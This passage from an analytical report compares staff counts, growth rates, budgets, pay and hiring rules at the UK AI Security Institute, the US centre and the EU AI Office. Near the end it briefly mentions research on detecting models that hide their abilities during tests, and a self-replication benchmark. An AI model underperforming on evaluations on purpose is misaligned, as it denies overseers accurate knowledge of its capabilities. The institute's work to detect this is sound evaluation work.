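Complaints about slow enforcement began before the AI Office had its powers. In July, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, told Soares that Europe had responded to OpenAI's hacking incident with "silence". That was a little unfair to the AI Office, which could not yet compel OpenAI to answer questions.

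*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace of enforcement and the resources behind it, including from an ally of its president, Ursula von der Leyen. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong AI rules, publishes the newsletter, but criticism from a von der Leyen ally is harder to dismiss as lobbying. In November civil society groups urged EU leaders to support full enforcement.

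It is hard to tell how much of the delay comes from a lack of staff, and four months without a fine under the AI Act is weak evidence of a shortage. The steps reported by early December were requests and questions, the mildest of the three powers, but the office is supposed to start with these under the law, and companies need time to reply. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission had a larger team and opened its first cases within months, but it also imposed no fines in the first year.

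Politics may also have slowed the office, and hiring more engineers would not make the Commission more willing to fine American companies. In July Donald Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price" after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP, told Dagens PS that Washington might treat AI enforcement as an attack on American business. A Commission official told Soares that the office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with companies.

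The shortage forces the office to choose among enforcement priorities. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who became co-chair of the Advisory Forum in November, warned in August against devoting all enforcement resources to hacking and loss of control, because the AI Act covers many other risks. Chloé Touzet gave roughly the opposite advice, to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. An office with 160 people supervising models might be able to do both, but this one has about 40. Most of its technical staff come from fields such as cybersecurity, and the recruits who could widen its expertise will not start until 2027.

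## Growth rates and limits compared

At about the same age, the UK institute had about twice as many people working on advanced models as the AI Office. The institute had about 90 technical staff 28 months after the government announced it, while the AI Office's AI Safety unit had about 40 people 30 months after the Commission set up the Office. The US centre has never published a headcount, but after 34 months its budget would have supported only about 33 people at IFP's assumed cost per employee.

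### The counts side by side

The table measures age from April 2023 for the UK institute, November 2023 for the US centre and February 2024 for the AI Office. A blank cell means no reliable figure exists.

| Body | Date | Months since founding | Total staff | Technical or safety staff | Annual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Autumn 2023 | 5–7 | | 14 | |
| UK institute | February 2024 | 10 | | 23 | |
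| UK institute | May 2024 | 13 | | over 30 | about £50m |
| UK institute | August 2025 | 28 | about 250 | about 90 | £66m |
| UK institute | June 2026 | 38 | | over 100 | £60m |
| US centre | April 2024 | 5 | | | up to $10m |
| US centre | September 2026 | 34 | | | about $15m, including a loan |
| AI Office | May 2025 | 15 | 100 | | |
| AI Office | Autumn 2025 | 19 | over 125 | | |
| AI Office | August 2026 | 30 | about 145 | 35 to low 40s | |

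The AI Office has no budget figures in the table because the best-known estimate, €46.5 million, does not come with a stated period.

The figure of 14 comes from a ministerial answer republished by Parallel Parliament. The answer is undated, but it refers to the Frontier AI Taskforce, a name the government used from 7 September 2023 until that November. Unlike most of the British figures, 14 is an exact count. It also fits the estimates based on the team's combined experience, which were about seven researchers in early September and about 20 by the end of October.

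The AI Security Institute has given two different figures for its total staff. In August 2025 it claimed to employ around 250 people, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. But its advert for a new director gave a total of "approximately 200 staff". The advert is undated, though it probably appeared after the previous director left in autumn 2025. If both figures are right and count the same groups, the institute lost about 50 people while its technical team grew. More likely, they count different groups, and the 250 includes secondees or contractors.

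Given either total, the New York Times's May 2026 figure of "roughly 100 employees" very likely covers only the technical staff. On the August 2025 figures, about 160 people worked in policy, operations and other non-technical jobs, so a government that wants 90 testers may also have to employ many other people. IFP assumes one support worker for every six to ten technical staff and considers this in line with the UK institute. The comparison is believable only if most of the 160 were policy specialists rather than support staff.

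### How fast the British team doubled

Doubling time is how long a team would take to double if it kept growing at the same percentage rate. The formula uses the natural logarithm, ln:

doubling time = interval × ln 2 / ln(later count / earlier count)

The UK institute had at least 31 technical staff in May 2024 and about 90 in August 2025, 15 months later. That is a doubling time of about 9.8 months (15 × ln 2 / ln(90/31)).

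| Period | Technical staff | Doubling time | Net gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 to February 2024 | 1 to 23 | 1.7 months | 2.9 |
| February to May 2024 | 23 to 31 | 8.0 months | 2.3 |
| May 2024 to August 2025 | 31 to 90 | 9.8 months | 3.9 |
| August 2025 to June 2026 | 90 to 101 | 60 months | 1.1 |
| June 2023 to June 2026 | 1 to 101 | 5.4 months | 2.8 |
| May 2024 to June 2026 | 31 to 101 | 14.7 months | 2.8 |

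The choice of starting date changes the doubling time far more than the monthly gain. The institute gained 2.8 people a month from either date, but its staff doubled every 5.4 months when measured from June 2023 and took almost three times as long when measured from May 2024. Starting from a team of one makes growth look faster because a single hire doubles the team.

The monthly gain in staff is the better guide to how fast the institute could grow. Until August 2025 the gain stayed between about two and four people, with no sign that a bigger team recruited proportionally faster. At three people a month, a team of 30 would double in ten months and a team of 100 in almost three years.

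The apparent slowdown after August 2025 may not be real, because the table uses the lowest number consistent with the AI Security Institute's claim of "over 100" staff. If the true figure in June was 130, the institute gained four people a month and its doubling time was 19 months rather than five years. A real slowdown is plausible because annual funding fell by £6 million that April, but the published counts are too imprecise to confirm it.

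The vagueness of the May 2024 figure matters much less. If "over 30" meant 35, the doubling time to August 2025 would rise only from 9.8 to 11 months.

### Transfers and recruits in Brussels

The AI Office grew from about 60 people in June 2024 to about 145 in August 2026. That is a net gain of 3.3 people a month and a doubling time of 20 months. The original 60 already worked for the Commission, and counting them as recruits would raise the monthly gain to 5.7.

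The opposite mistake is to count the planned staff of 140 as already employed when the office opened, as the Law Society Gazette article implied. On that count, the office would have gained five people in two years and, at that rate, would need about 42 years to double its staff.

Even 3.3 a month probably overstates recruitment. The published total rose from 100 in May 2025 to at least 126 in September, or more than six a month, at around the time the office gained its health and life sciences unit. Some of the additional staff may have moved from elsewhere in the Commission. Part of the rise may also come from a change of measure, because the May figure covers full-time positions and the September figure covers staff.

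In the European Business Review, Axel Voss recalled a December 2023 promise of 80 additional staff for the AI Act. The office had added about that many by August 2026, 32 months later, but spread them across six units, most of which do not enforce the Act.

The AI Safety unit grew more slowly than the office as a whole. If it started with nobody in June 2024, it has since grown by about 1.5 people a month, roughly half the UK institute's rate for technical staff. Counting only technical staff would widen the gap, since the unit's total includes some people without technical backgrounds.

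The Commission wants to hire faster in 2027. Politis counted 71 people in the two enforcement units, and filling 40 more posts would bring them to 111, a rise of 56%. If all the recruits arrived by the end of December 2027, the units would gain an average of 2.4 people a month from August 2026. If ten of the existing staff left by then, the rise would be 42%.

### Pay in one currency

All three bodies pay far less than the leading AI companies. The table converts the British salaries at $1.35 to the pound, the rate in Transformer's article.

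| Employer | Annual pay | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office, 2025 | $55,000–$120,000 | advertised salaries |
| UK institute, August 2026 | $88,000–$196,000 | technical staff, including the allowance |
| US centre, 2025 | $99,000–$195,000 | lowest scientific salary in NIST's budget request to the General Schedule maximum |
| Leading AI companies, 2025 | $1 million or more | packages that technical staff "can easily earn" |
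| Leading AI companies, 2026 | several million dollars | packages that UK institute staff reportedly gave up |

The company figures are the weakest part of the comparison. The 2025 figure comes from Transformer and the 2026 figure from the New York Times. Transformer also reports that a few people earn hundreds of millions of dollars. Neither article matches jobs by role or experience. Someone who tests models at a company may well earn less than someone who trains them, and the packages probably include shares that could lose value.

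Still, the gap is too large for these doubts to matter much. A $1 million package is about five times the highest ordinary salary at the UK institute or the US centre, and eight times the highest advertised by the AI Office. The gap is somewhat smaller for EU staff because they pay little tax.

Changing the pay rules alone would not close the pay gap. At $1 million each, 100 technical staff would cost $100 million a year, more than the UK institute's entire budget of £66 million (about $89 million). A public body can improve its offer, but it has to rely on people who want the job for reasons other than pay.

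### Money and pay as explanations

The US centre provides the best evidence that money limits growth. Its annual appropriation stayed at up to $10 million for three years while its tasks multiplied. Even if it had filled all 33 places its 2026 budget could support, it would have gained only about one person a month since November 2023. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of government spending that Britain gives its institute. That figure reflects priority rather than need, since testing a model does not cost ten times as much in a country with ten times the budget.

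Lack of money does not explain slow hiring in every case. The Commission planned to hire 80 people for the AI Office in 2024 and took money from an existing programme to fund the posts, but it was still filling them in 2025. The UK institute could also have afforded to hire faster, because its technical salaries probably took up less than a quarter of its budget. A body needs money to grow, but beyond a certain point more money does not speed up hiring.

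Low pay partly explains why the AI Office lagged behind the UK institute. Its salaries were the lowest of the three bodies, and at least two of its employees moved to the institute in 2025. However, the after-tax difference was small for junior staff, and some candidates dropped out because hiring took too long. Low pay and slow hiring make each other worse, because candidates with the best alternatives are least willing to wait.

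The comparison between Britain and America is strong evidence against pay as the main limit on hiring. The US centre's ordinary maximum salary is almost identical to the UK institute's, yet the centre could afford only about a third as many people as the institute had technical staff. The institute recruited 90 technical staff while offering perhaps a fifth of what they could earn elsewhere.

### Hiring rules and political support

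Hiring procedures appear to have limited growth most at the AI Office. It was still recruiting technology specialists more than eight months after its first call for applications closed, and it could hire only EU citizens. The UK institute accepted applicants of almost any nationality for many technical jobs, and from 2024 it could fill some of them without open competition.

But those British exceptions came too late to explain the institute's initial rapid growth, because it had already hired 23 researchers by early February 2024. The US centre also fits the explanation poorly, because it could use direct-hire authority for certain AI jobs from December 2023, and faster hiring would not have provided money for more salaries.

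British hiring also involves many steps. In August 2026 AISI put candidates for a technical programme manager's job through four interviews and a take-home exercise. The job required security clearance, and applicants were normally expected to have lived in the UK for five years. Lengthy clearance can keep experts without a long history in Britain from sharing what they know in classified settings, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, which also describes frustration with rigid promotion. The institute's advantage may come more from the range of people it can consider than from faster hiring.

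Most of the UK institute's growth from 31 to 90 technical staff came after Labour replaced Rishi Sunak's government in July 2024, so it did not depend on one prime minister's enthusiasm. Political support does seem to explain the UK's growth in 2023, when Sunak released one of his own senior officials to run the taskforce.

The UK institute grew without a law setting out its role, and it grew faster than the EU AI Office, which had a detailed law from the start. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung wrote that the UK government planned to set out the institute's role in an act of Parliament. Two years later the institute still had no legal power over developers, but it had more than doubled its technical staff.

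Changes of leadership are a poor measure of political support. The UK institute had three directors in about a year. Adam Beaumont took over from Ollie Ilott in autumn 2025, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported, and Henry de Zoete was director by September 2026. The US centre also had three people in charge in 2026.

The UK institute also showed signs of strain. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a meeting request. The July reorganisation of government may have caused the delay. But the new government had a cabinet-level AI minister, as Computer Weekly reported, and in October it promised the institute another £120 million. The US centre received new tasks and closer attention from the White House but was still waiting for more money.

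Political support seems to help when it produces money or exceptions to the rules. In Britain it produced both, so their effects are hard to separate. The evidence covers only three bodies, with no headcount for one of them, so it cannot show how much each explanation contributes. It does suggest that the US centre's main problem was too little money, while the AI Office's was a slow, restrictive hiring system.

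### Different mandates and a shared pool

The three bodies do different jobs, so their staffing may not be directly comparable. The AI Office has well over 100 responsibilities, according to Transformer, and many of them call for lawyers or policy specialists. Risto Uuk told Transformer that many of the UK institute's staff may work entirely on advanced models, without a regulator's duties. The US centre does testing but must also help "ensure U.S. dominance" of international technical standards, according to NIST.

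The bodies have different duties, which is a good reason not to rank them by total staff. The AI Office has not failed just because it has 145 employees and the UK institute had 250. Comparing the institute's technical staff with the AI Office's AI Safety unit is fairer, though it leaves out the EU's enforcement lawyers. Different duties do less to explain the US centre's small staff, since its range of duties is a reason for it to be larger.

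The bodies also recruit from the same small group of specialists, so their growth rates are not independent. When an AI Office employee moves to the UK institute, the institute's headcount rises and the Office's falls, while the total number of public testers stays the same. The two known moves are too few to change any of the rates above, but losing two experienced people from a unit of 40 could delay a whole set of tests.

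Nationality rules restrict hiring more at the EU and US bodies than at the UK one. The AI Office requires EU citizenship, and the US centre requires American citizenship and work in person in Washington or San Francisco, according to Longterm Wiki, which cites a source from February 2026. The UK institute can recruit from both groups for many of its technical jobs, but a researcher with only British citizenship cannot join either of the others. Part of Britain's advantage may therefore come from hiring people the other two could have hired, and other governments could not all copy it at once without competing for the same people.

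### Headcount and testing

The UK institute has not clearly tested models faster as its staff has grown. Ilott and Leung counted 16 evaluated models in its first year. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) reported a total of more than 30 by December 2025. The institute therefore tested at least 15 more in 13 months, about the same pace as before, although its technical team had grown to around 90.

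The number of models tested is a poor measure of what the extra staff achieved, because the number worth testing depends mainly on how often companies release them. The institute was also doing more demanding work, which isn't reflected in counts of models tested or staff. Beaumont lists a new benchmark for early signs of self-replication, methods for detecting models that hide their abilities during tests, and a study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants.

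The US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, probably with a much smaller team. The totals measure different things, so they don't show that the US centre was more efficient. One model can go through several evaluations, and a quick test of a public model takes far less work than weeks spent trying to break an unreleased model's safeguards. The UK institute's biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic were the slower kind, and Beaumont reports that they found dozens of vulnerabilities.
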